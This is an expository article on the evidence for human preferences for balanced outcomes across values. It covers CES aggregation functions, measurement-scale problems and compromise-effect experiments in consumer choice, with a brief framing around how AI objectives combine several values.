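# Do People Prefer Balanced Outcomes Across Their Values? The Empirical Evidence and Its Bearing on AI Objectives

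## What it means to prefer a balanced outcome

Most important choices affect several things that people care about. A patient may have to choose between a treatment that adds more years of life and one with milder side effects, and a town may have to choose between more police and better schools. Roughly speaking, a person who prefers balance would choose a result that is fairly good on every count over one that is excellent on one count and poor on another. Economists and psychologists have looked for this preference in many kinds of experiments and surveys. It is still unclear whether they have found a stable preference or a habit that depends on how the options are presented.

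Designers of AI objectives care whether people prefer balanced outcomes because a system that simply adds up scores can accept a severe loss on one value in return for a large enough gain on another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls this failure "hierarchical collapse". Some designers propose objectives that reward balance instead, and one reason they give is that people want it.

A value dimension is a respect in which an outcome can be better or worse, such as health, freedom or honesty. An aggregation function is a rule that combines an outcome's scores on several value dimensions into one overall score. The most familiar is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. Suppose one outcome scores 50 on health and 50 on freedom, and another scores 100 on health and 20 on freedom. With both weights set to one, the second outcome wins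 by 120 to 100. If the scores are multiplied together instead, the first wins by 2,500 to 2,000. The results differ because in the sum a point of health always makes up for a lost point of freedom, while in the product it takes more health to make up for that point when less freedom is left.

### One family of rules

Economists describe this difference with a single number, the elasticity of substitution (σ). The exchange rate between the two dimensions is how many points of health a person would give up for one more point of freedom. This rate normally rises as health grows relative to freedom. The elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of the two scores for a one per cent change in the exchange rate. The smaller σ is, the more the rate changes as the scores become unbalanced.

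The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") is a family of aggregation functions, each of which has the same σ everywhere:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = (λ₁x₁^ρ + … + λₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here the x's are the scores, the λ's are weights that add up to one, and ρ is a number no greater than one. Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution* (2015) traces the family to a 1961 paper on industrial production by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow.

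Three special cases matter most. At ρ = 1, the formula is the weighted sum and σ is infinite. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula approaches a weighted product. This follows from L'Hôpital's rule, because the logarithm of F is a fraction whose numerator and denominator both approach zero, and its limit is the weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores, which is the logarithm of a weighted product. This case is called the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) notes that it ranks outcomes exactly as the sum of the logarithms of their scores does. As ρ falls without limit, σ approaches 0 and F approaches the lowest score. This is the minimum rule, or maximin, which depends only on the worst dimension.

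The table below shows how the two outcomes compare with equal weights. The last column gives the exchange rate at (100, 20), which is 5 to the power 1/σ.

| Rule | ρ | σ | (50, 50) | (100, 20) | Health points worth giving up for one freedom point at (100, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | unlimited | 100 | 120 | 1 |
| Sum of square roots | ½ | 2 | 14.14 | 14.47 | 2.24 |
| Nash product | 0 (limit) | 1 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 5 |
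| Minimum rule | −∞ (limit) | 0 | 50 | 20 | unlimited |

Under the square-root rule, freedom counts for more as it gets scarcer, yet (100, 20) still ranks above (50, 50). A large enough total can outweigh a mild preference for balance. On these scales, the ranking switches at a σ of about 1.54. If a CES function with equal weights describes a person's preferences, choosing (50, 50) implies a σ below that figure, and choosing (100, 20) implies a σ anywhere above it.

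With only these two outcomes, a weighted sum ranks (50, 50) first if the weight on health is below 0.375 and the rest is on freedom. If we add a third outcome, (20, 100), no choice of weights puts (50, 50) first, because it always scores 50 while one of the two lopsided outcomes scores at least 60. The Nash product still ranks (50, 50) first, with 2,500 against 2,000 for each of the others. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* lists the general form of this limit among the faults of weighted sums. Where the boundary of possible outcomes bends inward, no set of weights selects the outcomes on that part of the boundary.

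AI research already uses the same family. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) applies it to reinforcement learning with several objectives, and *Projection Optimization* (2025) applies it to training language models. It also has a long history as a measure of fairness, applied across people instead of value dimensions. Goel and Plaut (2020), in *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing*, credit that use to the economist Anthony Atkinson and call ρ the "inequality aversion" parameter. The same algebra works in both settings, but people's preferences may not carry over, since a person can dislike inequality between neighbours and still be happy with a life that fulfils some of their values much more than others.

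### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A concave function has a graph that bends downward, so each further unit adds less than the one before. (A straight line also counts, as the limiting case in which each unit adds the same.) For a function of several scores, concavity means that the function's value halfway between two outcomes is at least the average of its values at those outcomes. Unlike concavity, which is a property of a formula, convexity here is a property of a person's ranking. Preferences are convex if a mixture of two equally liked outcomes is at least as good as either of them.

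When people say that humans prefer balance, they may mean any of these:

- Diminishing returns: each further point of health adds less than the last, and likewise for freedom.
- Mixtures beat extremes: given two outcomes that a person likes equally, something in between is better.
- Equal scores are best: the ideal outcome has the same score on every dimension.
- The middle option is best: out of the options on the table, people should or do take the one between the others.

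Under a concave aggregation function, the point halfway between two outcomes scores at least as high as the average of their scores. If the two outcomes tie, this mixture therefore scores at least as high as either one, and it scores higher if the function is strictly concave. For example, (50, 50) and (100, 25) tie under the Nash product at 2,500, while the point halfway between them, (75, 37.5), has a product of 2,812.5. The product itself is not concave, but it ranks outcomes the same way as the sum of their logarithms, which is. Under a plain sum, the mixture is only as good as the original outcomes, because a mixture of two outcomes with equal totals has that same total.

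The better outcome in this example, (75, 37.5), is less equal than (50, 50), so preferring mixtures is not the same as preferring equal scores. A balanced chooser's pick depends on how much of one dimension must be given up to gain more of the other. All three outcomes lie on the line where health plus twice freedom equals 150, so each extra point of freedom means two fewer points of health. On this line, a chooser with an equally weighted CES function picks a ratio of health to freedom of 2 to the power σ. The best point is (75, 37.5) under the Nash product, (100, 25) under the sum of square roots, (150, 0) under the sum, and (50, 50) only under the minimum rule. Choosers between the minimum and the sum pick more health than freedom because giving up one point of freedom gains two points of health. The curved members of the family all pick equal scores only when the weights match this trade-off.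 Here, that means giving freedom twice the weight of health, which makes (50, 50) the best point for all of them.

Someone who wanted equality for its own sake would need a different kind of rule. Moore and colleagues give one for groups of people, adapted from a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. It takes the total and subtracts a penalty for the gaps between the scores. With a weight of 0.4 on the total and 0.6 on the gap, (50, 50) comes to 40 and (60, 50) comes to 38. A person with that rule would turn down ten extra points of health, even at no loss elsewhere, because they would make the scores unequal. This rule is concave, so a concave rule can include a preference for equal scores, but it doesn't have to, and most of the usual concave functions don't.

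The claim about the middle option has even less to do with concavity. A fixed aggregation function scores each outcome independently of the other options. Someone who follows the Nash product ranks (50, 50) above (100, 20) whether the third option is (20, 80), which makes (50, 50) the middle option, or (150, 5), which makes (100, 20) the middle option. If adding an option raises another option's share of choices relative to a rival by making it the middle one (the compromise effect), no fixed function can account for the change, whether or not it is concave.

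Adding random error to a fixed utility function does not solve the problem, at least when the error takes its standard form. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual model of noisy choice in AI research, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. In that model, the odds between two options never depend on a third. If people choose (50, 50) over (100, 20) by two to one, and a third option attracts 10 per cent of them, the other 90 per cent must split 60 to 30.

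Someone who maximizes a fixed concave function can still appear to prefer middle options. For example, a person who maximizes the Nash product, which multiplies the two amounts together, will choose (75, 37.5) over (50, 50) and (100, 25). If (125, 12.5) replaces (50, 50), they will still choose (75, 37.5), even though it is now at one end of the set. A single choice of a middle option is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to change the extreme options and see whether the choice changes too.

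Diminishing returns, which many people treat as the reason mixtures are good, do favour mixtures when overall value is a sum of separate parts, one for each dimension. They may not when having more on one dimension makes gains on another less valuable. A person might get diminishing enjoyment from both quiet and city life, and still prefer either a village or a city centre to a suburb with some of each. Suppose the overall score is 3x + 3y − x²/200 − y²/200 − xy/50, with x and y between 0 and 100. Each dimension has diminishing returns throughout this range, yet (100, 0) and (0, 100) both score 250, while (50, 50) scores 225.

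### Units and zero points

The comparisons so far have taken the scores as given, but researchers have to choose a scale for freedom. Suppose that a second researcher uses units half the size, so that every freedom score doubles. The outcomes become (50, 100) and (100, 40), and the sum now favours the first, by 150 to 140, even though the outcomes themselves haven't changed. The sum of square roots also reverses, to 17.07 against 16.32. The Nash products both double, to 5,000 and 4,000, so the first outcome still ranks higher. Goel and Plaut note that the Nash product is the only member of the CES family whose rankings are unaffected by this kind of rescaling.

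Doubling the freedom scores does not change which outcome the minimum rule favours (50 beats 40), but a larger change can. Multiplying the original freedom scores by five gives outcomes of (50, 250) and (100, 100). The minimum rule now favours the second outcome, which was originally the lopsided one but now has equal scores. "Equal scores are best" therefore has no content until someone has fixed the units. For the weighted sum, at least, choosing units and choosing weights are the same decision, because halving the weight on freedom cancels the doubling of its scores. The claim that health and freedom "count equally" is also empty unless it specifies the units in which each is measured.

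The Nash product also has a weakness, because its ranking can depend on where the scale's zero point is set. If we add 30 to both freedom scores, as if the scale started from a lower floor, the outcomes become (50, 80) and (100, 50). The product's ranking reverses, with 4,000 for the first outcome and 5,000 for the second. The sum keeps its 20-point margin because both outcomes gain the same 30 points. Under the minimum rule, the two outcomes tie at 50.

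Measurement theory explains the pattern. On a ratio scale, such as length, only the unit is arbitrary. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, the zero is arbitrary too. In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) call a statement meaningful only if its truth value stays the same under every permissible change of scale. They conclude that differences on an interval scale are meaningful but ratios are not. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) illustrates the problem with temperatures in Paris and Rome. The ordinary average is lower in Paris on both scales (10.4 against 11.2 in Celsius, 50.72 against 52.16 in Fahrenheit). The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values, is higher in Paris in Celsius (5.40 against 5.27) but lower in Paris in Fahrenheit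 (46.74 against 48.17).

Years of life have a natural zero, but a rating of freedom or honesty out of 100 has no zero that anyone would defend with confidence, so multiplying such ratings depends on a choice of zero that the raters never made. If only the order of the scores means anything, conclusions about mixtures also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. For example, replacing every score with its logarithm turns the Nash product into a plain sum of the new scores, which has no curvature.

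Anyone who multiplies scores together has to stipulate where zero lies on each scale. If any score is zero, the whole product is zero whatever the other scores are, and two negative scores multiply into a positive. Moore and colleagues observe that the product breaks down for scores below one, so they use only scores of one or more. Lampariello, Sagratella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization*, take a more general approach. They measure each objective as a gain over a reference level, an idea borrowed from bargaining theory, and then apply the product, the minimum rule or another CES function to the gains. One way they suggest to set the reference level is to make it slightly worse than the worst result on each objective among the efficient outcomes, which are those that cannot be improved on one objective without doing worse on another.

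This is sensible engineering, but if the reference level depends on which outcomes are available, the rule is no longer a fixed function. Suppose the reference is ten points below the worst available score on each value. With only (50, 50) and (100, 20) available, the reference is (40, 10). The gains are (10, 40) and (60, 10), their products are 400 and 600, and the rule picks (100, 20). If (20, 80) is added, the reference drops to (10, 10). The products become 1,600 for (50, 50), 900 for (100, 20) and 700 for (20, 80), so the rule now picks (50, 50), which has become the middle option.

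### What choices without risk can reveal

Suppose the scales are settled and a researcher watches someone make thousands of choices between two outcomes, with no risk involved. From these choices the researcher can work out the person's indifference curves, the lines that join outcomes the person likes equally. The researcher could also ask directly how much freedom would have to come with 100 points of health to make an outcome exactly as good as (50, 50). The answer measures σ. If health and freedom have equal weight, an answer of 0 fits the sum, about 17 fits the sum of square roots, 25 fits the Nash product and 50 fits the minimum rule.

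The question presumes that the person has an answer, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people always do. They argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks them, and that people construct preferences from reasons and values as the need arises. A person in that position may be unable to choose between the two outcomes, even after one of them is slightly improved, and an indifference curve cannot represent this.

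Even where indifference curves exist, they show only how outcomes rank, not how much better one is than another. Suppose three people score outcomes by their levels of freedom and health. The first uses the product, the second the sum of the logarithms, and the third the square of the product. For (50, 50) and (100, 20), their scores are 2,500 and 2,000, then 7.82 and 7.60, then 6.25 million and 4 million. They agree on the ranking of this pair and every other. But if freedom stays at 50 and health rises one point at a time, each point adds the same amount to the first person's score, less and less to the second's, and more and more to the third's. All three would make the same riskless choices, so such choices cannot show that anyone's utility function is concave. Bergstrom makes the same distinction for the CES family, where raising the function to a power above one destroys its concavity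 but leaves the indifference curves unchanged. An analyst can recover the logarithms and their diminishing returns by requiring the function to be a sum of separate terms, but that requirement is the analyst's assumption, since the choices fit the other versions equally well.

The three people can choose differently when gambles are involved, if each maximises the average of their own score. Suppose the choice is between (50, 50) for certain and a coin toss between (25, 25) and (75, 75). The person who uses the product prefers the toss, which averages 3,125 against 2,500, and so does the person who uses its square. The person who uses logarithms prefers the certain outcome, by 7.82 to 7.54. The gamble involves no trade-off between health and freedom, since the two scores rise and fall together. People can disagree about it and still make the same choice every time they compare a balanced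 outcome with a lopsided one.

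## Experiments that add an option to the choice

Since the 1980s, marketing researchers have tested people's preference for middle options, mostly among consumer products, by keeping one option the same and changing the others.

In the standard design, the researcher starts with two products that trade off two attributes, such as quality and price, so that neither is better on both. One group of people chooses between these two. Another group chooses among the same two and a third that makes one of them the middle option, for example by having a higher quality and a higher price than either. Because the researcher assigns people to the groups at random, the two groups should have similar tastes. If the relative popularity of the original products differs greatly between the groups, the third product is the likely cause.

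Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, added an option to a choice between Minolta cameras, using pictures and descriptions from a shop catalogue. In a group of 106 students, half chose a basic model at $169.99 and half a better one at $239.99. A second group of 115 could also choose a top model at $469.99, and 22 per cent chose the basic camera, 57 per cent the middle one and 21 per cent the top one. Of those in the second group who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, 72 per cent chose the $239.99 model, compared with 50 per cent in the first group. The researchers got the same result when everyone first looked through five cameras, including these three, so the effect did not depend on people learning about the market from the third camera.

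### What fixed preferences predict

A made-up example shows why this result is strange. Suppose 50 per cent of people choose A and 50 per cent choose B when those are the only options. When C is added, making B the middle option, 20 per cent choose A, 50 per cent choose B and 30 per cent choose C. B's absolute share (its share of all choices) is still 50 per cent, but its relative share (its share of the choices that went to A or B) has risen from 50 to 71 per cent (50 out of 70).

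The table compares this pattern with two others that could have arisen with C attracting the same 30 per cent.

| | A | B (middle) | C | B's relative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and B available | 50 | 50 | – | 50% |
| C added, fixed convex preferences | 50 | 20 | 30 | 29% |
| C added, standard noisy choice | 35 | 35 | 30 | 50% |
| C added, compromise effect | 20 | 50 | 30 | 71% |

The row for convex preferences assumes that B is a mixture of A and C. With such preferences, a mixture is never worse than both of its components, so people who prefer A to B must like B at least as much as C, and they keep choosing A. C therefore takes all its support from people who would otherwise have chosen B. The row for noisy choice uses Boltzmann rationality, under which adding C doesn't change the odds between A and B. Varied tastes and noise together would normally put B's relative share between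 29 and 50 per cent.

Fixed preferences can produce the last row only if 30 per cent of people rank C first, A second and B last. These people would prefer both extremes to the middle, which is the opposite of a preference for balance. The compromise effect is therefore evidence that choices depend on context. If choices came from a fixed concave function, adding a new extreme would most reduce the share of people choosing the option next to it.

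Simonson and Tversky call this last prediction the betweenness inequality and derive it from fixed preferences under assumptions they consider very plausible. Chernev (2004), in *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice*, notes that the effect also conflicts with the noisy model's constant odds, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

A rise in B's absolute share would be even harder to explain, because someone with fixed preferences, convex or not, has no reason to switch from A to B when C is added. If preferences are fixed, adding an option cannot make an existing one more popular, a principle that economists call regularity. The middle camera's absolute share rose from 50 to 57 per cent, but with groups of this size the difference is only about one standard error.

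### Calculators, batteries and mouthwash

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, had predicted and demonstrated the effect three years earlier in a study of 372 students and five kinds of product. An option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle one. Nine of the eleven differences were statistically significant, one of them only at the 10 per cent level.

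For calculators, Simonson gave every group three models from a range, shifting the set along the range from one group to the next. Each step up the range added eight functions and raised the chance of needing a repair within two years by two percentage points. The table gives the percentage of each group that chose each model.

| Calculator | Chance of repair | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
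| 8 functions | 1% | 5 | – | – |
| 16 functions | 3% | 48 | 26 | – |
| 24 functions | 5% | 47 | 45 | 36 |
| 32 functions | 7% | – | 29 | 40 |
| 40 functions | 9% | – | – | 24 |

If people had fixed convex preferences, the 5 per cent of group 1 who chose the simplest model would choose the 16-function model if the simplest were missing. The 48 per cent who chose the 16-function model would not want one with 32. About 53 per cent of group 2 should therefore have chosen the 16-function model, but only 26 per cent did. By the same reasoning, 71 per cent of group 3 should have chosen the 24-function model, but only 36 per cent did.

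Noise could account for part of these gaps. The standard noisy model predicts only that the odds of choosing one calculator over another stay the same from group to group, and the results depart less from that prediction. Among those who chose either the 16-function or the 24-function model, 51 per cent chose the simpler one when it was in the middle and 37 per cent when it was at the end. For the 24-function and 32-function models, the figures were 61 and 47 per cent. Both differences only just reach significance at the 5 per cent level.

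The students also knew the range of each attribute on the market. Calculators had between 6 and 98 functions, so a model with 16 or 24 was in the middle of the set but near the bottom of the market. If people have a stable idea of a balanced calculator, the three models they are shown should not change it.

In Simonson's test with calculator batteries, students could not switch to the added option. One battery lasted 12 hours and had a 2 per cent chance of corroding, and the other lasted 14 hours and had a 4 per cent chance. When students saw only these two, 57 per cent chose the 12-hour battery. A second group also saw an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk of corrosion, which made the 12-hour battery the middle one, and 66 per cent chose it. A third group instead saw an unavailable 16-hour battery, which put the 14-hour battery in the middle, and the 12-hour battery's share fell to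 40 per cent. All three groups could choose only between the same two batteries, so fixed preferences of any shape would produce the same split in each group, apart from chance. The gap between 66 and 40 per cent is more than four standard errors.

Each mouthwash had a rating for fresh breath and a rating for killing germs, and the two added up to 140. When the product rated 70 on both was the middle option, 42 per cent of students chose it. When it was at the end of the set, only 17 per cent chose it, while 47 per cent chose the new middle option, which was rated 80 and 60. An option's position in the set mattered more here than whether its ratings were equal. Other experiments have tested the effect of equal ratings directly.

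The students' own tastes still mattered. Before they chose, Simonson asked them how important each attribute was and used a weighted sum to estimate how much each student would value each product. Both these estimates and the middle position helped to predict the choices. For two products of the same estimated value, being in the middle multiplied the odds of being chosen by about 1.9. People may therefore have fairly stable tastes that the set of options shifts but does not replace.

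### Compromise and polarization

Simonson and Tversky use the term extremeness aversion for two patterns. In compromise, the middle option gains relative share whichever extreme the researcher adds. In polarization, it gains relative share for only one of the two extremes.

They found polarization with cassette players. The three models were an Emerson at $39.99, a mid-range Sony at $64.99 and a top Sony at $149.99. Separate groups chose from each pair and from all three.

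| Cassette player | Emerson or mid-range Sony | Mid-range or top Sony | Emerson or top Sony | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson | 45% | – | 51% | 9% |
| Mid-range Sony | 55% | 40% | – | 48% |
| Top Sony | – | 60% | 49% | 43% |

Adding the top Sony raised the mid-range Sony's relative share against the Emerson from 55 to 84 per cent. Adding the Emerson raised the mid-range Sony's relative share against the top Sony only from 40 to 53 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. The Emerson and the top Sony were about equally popular when offered as a pair, but the top Sony was nearly five times as popular as the Emerson when all three were available.

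People avoided the lowest quality but were not put off by the highest price. If they wanted a balance between price and quality, they should have avoided both extremes. Simonson and Tversky found the same asymmetry with binoculars, dental insurance and personal computers. They suggest that people treat quality as the goal of a purchase and price as a means to it. In these cases, adding a middle option made people lean further towards quality.

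In some of their experiments, the middle option was the least popular of the three. One group of tests offered dental plans that covered between 50 and 90 per cent of costs, with higher premiums for more coverage. Another offered bets in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. In each of the six sets of options, between 13 and 25 per cent of people chose the middle one.

### Three measures of the same effect

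Researchers have measured extremeness aversion by the change in the middle option's relative share, by the change in its absolute share, and by the proportion of people who choose it in a single set. These measures can disagree. Suppose 80 per cent of people choose B over A, and adding C changes the shares to 4 per cent for A, 30 for B and 66 for C. B's relative share, its share among people who choose A or B, has risen from 80 to 88 per cent, which looks like a compromise effect, but its absolute share has fallen by 50 points and fewer than a third of people now choose it.

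The proportion of people who choose the middle option in a single set is the least useful of the three measures for deciding whether people have a stable preference for balance, because a fixed concave function can also give that option the highest value.

Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha (2016), in *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion*, combined 142 experimental observations. They found that people choose middle options significantly more often than other options, and they call the phenomenon robust. But its strength varied with the design of the experiment, by up to three times the average effect. It tended to be weaker when:

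- the trade-off was between price and quality
- the products were nondurable goods, which people use up quickly
- the researchers added a third option to a pair, instead of comparing two sets of three.

The effect tended to be stronger when the options differed on more dimensions, when their attributes were not numerical, when the products were more useful than enjoyable, and when the new option was at the high-quality end. The three measures sometimes gave very different effect sizes, and even opposite conclusions about which design features strengthen the effect, so this list of moderators depends partly on the measure.

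Choices between values usually involve more than two dimensions, so the finding about dimensions suggests that the preference for the middle option may be stronger in these choices than in the simple product experiments. However, even products with many attributes are quite different from outcomes that affect health, freedom and honesty.

An earlier, smaller analysis by the same three researchers, *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011), covered 83 comparisons from 13 studies. The middle option's relative and absolute shares both rose on average, after allowing for differences in design. Rises in absolute share were more likely when both sets had three options. This makes sense, because a third option added to a pair usually takes some choices from the middle one, which can hide its gain from being in the middle. Undergraduates did not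 differ significantly from other people, and neither sample size nor the distance between the options made a clear difference.

A later meta-analysis, Cai and Pleskac's *Where are the context effects?* (2023), gave less support to the claim about absolute shares. It covered 23 papers with 29,538 observations on the compromise effect and two related effects. All three effects reliably changed relative shares, but the compromise effect changed absolute shares only weakly. Adding a new extreme thus seldom raises the middle option's own share by much. More often, the middle option keeps roughly the same share while the opposite extreme loses support. Even this is the reverse of what fixed convex preferences predict, but it is little evidence that people are drawn to whatever is in the middle. Cai and Pleskac add that nearly all the studies arranged the options' attributes in one specific way,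 and that leading models of choice make different predictions for other arrangements.

The effect also occurs in perceptual judgements, where no values are at stake (Trueblood et al., 2013, *Not Just for Consumers*). A tendency to pick the middle option in choices between values might therefore have little to do with the values themselves.

### Real money, refusals and other changes to the design

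Most of this evidence comes from people who imagined a purchase. In *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, Lang (2026) reviewed 460 tests of the compromise effect and 14 other effects of the choice set, drawn from more than 40 years of articles in leading marketing journals. The tests were generally unrealistic, mainly because so many of the choices had no economic consequences. Lang lists three papers that compared the compromise effect in real and hypothetical choices. Two, both by Müller and colleagues, found a weaker effect when people had to pay for what they chose. The third, by Guo, found no clear difference.

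Unlike most experiments, shops also let customers leave without buying anything. According to Lang's review, Dhar and Simonson (2003) found a weaker compromise effect when people could decline all the options. Some people may choose the middle option only because they have to choose something, and such a choice is poor evidence of what they value. The review also reports weaker effects among people who know the product well and those who care more about price than quality. The form of payment may matter too, since the effect was larger with cash than with credit cards in the first experiment of *Swipe now, regret later?* (2025).

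Researchers have disagreed more about how the presentation of options affects choices, mainly over the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the original two makes that one more popular. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 studies in which people could taste a drink, look at a photograph or otherwise judge at least one attribute without numbers, and none showed an attraction effect. In a further experiment with gambles, adding an inferior option raised the riskier gamble's share from 14 to 28 per cent when the chances of winning were given as numbers. When a shaded wheel showed the chances instead, the share was 24 per cent without the inferior option and 26 per cent with it.

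The evidence suggests that the compromise effect does not share this weakness, so doubts about the attraction effect do not automatically apply to it. Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha found extremeness aversion more likely when attributes were not numerical, and Lang cites an experiment by Kim (2017) in which graphs strengthened the compromise effect.

Buying several units at once changes the result much more. Cheng, Chang and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of purchase quantity on the compromise effect*, asked 152 students to imagine buying orange juice. The brands had the same price and size but differed in vitamin C, fibre and other attributes. When students bought one bottle, adding a third brand raised the middle brand's relative share from 41 to 70 per cent. When they bought six, it rose only from 50 to 52 per cent. In a second experiment, with juice for later use, the share rose by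 38 percentage points for one bottle and 8 for six.

This does not show that people who buy six bottles care less about balance. If the middle brand is exactly halfway between the two end brands, three bottles of each end brand contain the same total vitamin C and fibre as six bottles of the middle brand, so someone who wants a balanced total has no reason to prefer either purchase. A person who buys a single bottle can get a mixture only by choosing the middle brand.

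Evidence from actual shopping is thinner. Lang reports that researchers have shown the compromise effect in real-world settings, but some of the most striking field evidence is for other effects. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* analysed a large set of wine purchases in the UK in 2025. Buyers favoured wines that were both better and cheaper than others in the choice set, which is an attraction effect, but frequent buyers showed it much less. Simonson and Tversky describe how Williams-Sonoma sold a bread-making machine for $275 and later added a larger one for $429. Few people bought the larger machine, but sales of the first nearly doubled. But with only two machines, neither was a middle option, and the story has no comparison group.

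### Larger experiments and larger choice sets

One large recent experiment found no compromise effect. Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025), in *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, asked 2,007 members of the public which Covid-19 patient should get the only available ventilator or dose of a drug. In the ventilator version, one patient had a 25 per cent chance of survival and could expect to live 11 years if they survived. Another had a 21 per cent chance and could expect 15 years. Some participants also saw a third patient, with a 16 per cent chance and 22 years, which made the second patient the middle option. Across both versions, the middle patient's relative share was 39 per cent without the third patient and 37 per cent with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

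About 1,300 participants made this comparison, far more than in the early product studies. Chances of survival and years of life are also closer to fundamental values than a camera's features are, so the result deserves some weight. But it comes from a single hypothetical scenario, and the researchers preregistered the test as exploratory. The design may also have put the middle patient at a slight disadvantage, because on a straight line between the other two patients, a 21 per cent chance of survival would go with nearly 16 years of life, not 15. The attraction effect did appear in the ventilator version, where adding a clearly worse-off patient raised the second patient's share from 38 to 48 per cent. So the set of options could influence these decisions, even though being in the middle did not help.

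People's choices depend on the number of options as well as their range. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies with 9,671 people, who chose objectively more extreme options from larger sets than from smaller ones. A larger set often contains several options near each end, so an option can be far from the centre without being the most extreme one. The trade-off people accept between two attributes can thus change with the number of options, and estimates of how much balance people want would differ between a short list and a long one.

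## Competing explanations of the compromise effect

Whether the compromise effect is evidence about people's values depends on what causes it. A person might pick the middle option by mistake, as a sensible guess, or because they hate giving up much of any one thing they value. Most of the explanations fit the basic result equally well, so the useful evidence comes from testing predictions on which they differ.

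One example can illustrate several of these explanations. Four laptops have the following scores for speed and battery life: O (100, 0), P (80, 20), Q (60, 40) and R (40, 60). A buyer who cares equally about both attributes and adds up the scores will give all four 100. In a choice between P and Q, the compromise effect means that adding R, which puts Q in the middle, makes buyers more likely to choose Q over P. Adding O does the same for P.

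### Loss aversion

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss from some reference point more weight than an equal gain. The reference point is often what a person already has, but Simonson and Tversky treat the other options in the set as reference points. Tversky and Simonson's *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993) models an option's value as depending partly on how it compares with each of the others.

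Suppose losses count twice as much as gains. Compared with Q, P gains 20 points of speed and loses 20 of battery life, for a score of 20 − 40 = −20. Q also scores −20 against P, so the two tie. Adding R gives Q another −20, for a total of −40. P gains and loses 40 points against R, which adds −40, for a total of −60. Q now beats P because the middle option never loses more than 20 points in a comparison. If O is added instead of R, P totals −40 and Q totals −60, so P wins.

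If this explanation is right, people should avoid extremes more on attributes where losses hurt more. *Extending Compromise Effect Models to Complex Buying Situations and Other Context Effects* (Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan, 2004) cites earlier research in which buyers were more averse to losses of quality than to losses on price. That fits the cassette player results, where people avoided the lowest quality but did not mind the highest price. Kivetz and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between power and price for loudspeakers.

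Eye-tracking research supports part of the mechanism. According to *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019), people typically compare options in pairs, one attribute at a time. But they could do this without giving losses extra weight. The paper's model has no separate penalty for losses. It values each attribute by the option's share of the pair's total, so 80 against 20 counts as 0.8.

### Concavity that moves with the choice set

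Kivetz and colleagues also proposed the contextual concavity model, in which people value each option by its gains over the worst level of each attribute in the set:

V(j; S) = Σₖ (vⱼₖ − minₖ)^cₖ

Here vⱼₖ is the value a person puts on option j's level of attribute k, regardless of the other options. The term minₖ is the lowest such value for attribute k in the choice set S. The exponent cₖ sets the curvature, and an exponent below one gives diminishing returns. The table applies the formula to the laptops, with both exponents set to ½.

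| Laptops available | Worst levels | O (100, 0) | P (80, 20) | Q (60, 40) | R (40, 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | (60, 20) | – | 4.47 | 4.47 | – |
| P, Q and R | (40, 20) | – | 6.32 | 8.94 | 6.32 |
| O, P and Q | (60, 0) | 6.32 | 8.94 | 6.32 | – |

When R is available, Q gains 20 points on each attribute, so its value is √20 + √20 = 8.94. When O is available instead, Q has the lowest speed in the set, so its speed adds nothing and its value is √40 = 6.32. Q therefore ties with P in the first set, beats it in the second and loses to it in the third, even though the laptop itself hasn't changed. By contrast, a fixed sum of square roots gives Q 14.07 and P 13.42 in every set. People can therefore behave as if their values were concave in every set they face without having any fixed concave function.

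Kivetz and colleagues found that their models predicted choices better than a model with fixed values. They also found that contextual concavity and loss aversion were equivalent, in theory and in their data. The equivalence is easier to see if the buyer measures gains and losses from the midpoint of the set, which is (60, 40) for P, Q and R. Q has no gains or losses, while P and R each gain 20 points and lose 20, for a total of −20 if losses count double. Counting losses double makes the value function steeper below this reference point than above it, and therefore concave. Models with a single reference point did better than those that compare every option with every other, as Tversky and Simonson's does.

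The researchers call these "as-if" models, meant to predict choices without describing how people make them. The models' success is therefore weak evidence that people find it painful to lose speed or battery life.

Whether people think about gains or losses also matters. Suppose the buyer of P, Q or R compares each laptop with the best level of each attribute, 80 for speed and 60 for battery life. P falls 40 points short on one attribute, R falls 40 short on the other, and Q falls 20 short on both. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of how people judge gains and losses, assumes that each further point of loss hurts less than the one before. Two moderate losses can then hurt more than one large one. If the pain of each loss is the square root of its size, the total is 8.94 for Q and 6.32 for P and R, so the middle option is now the worst.

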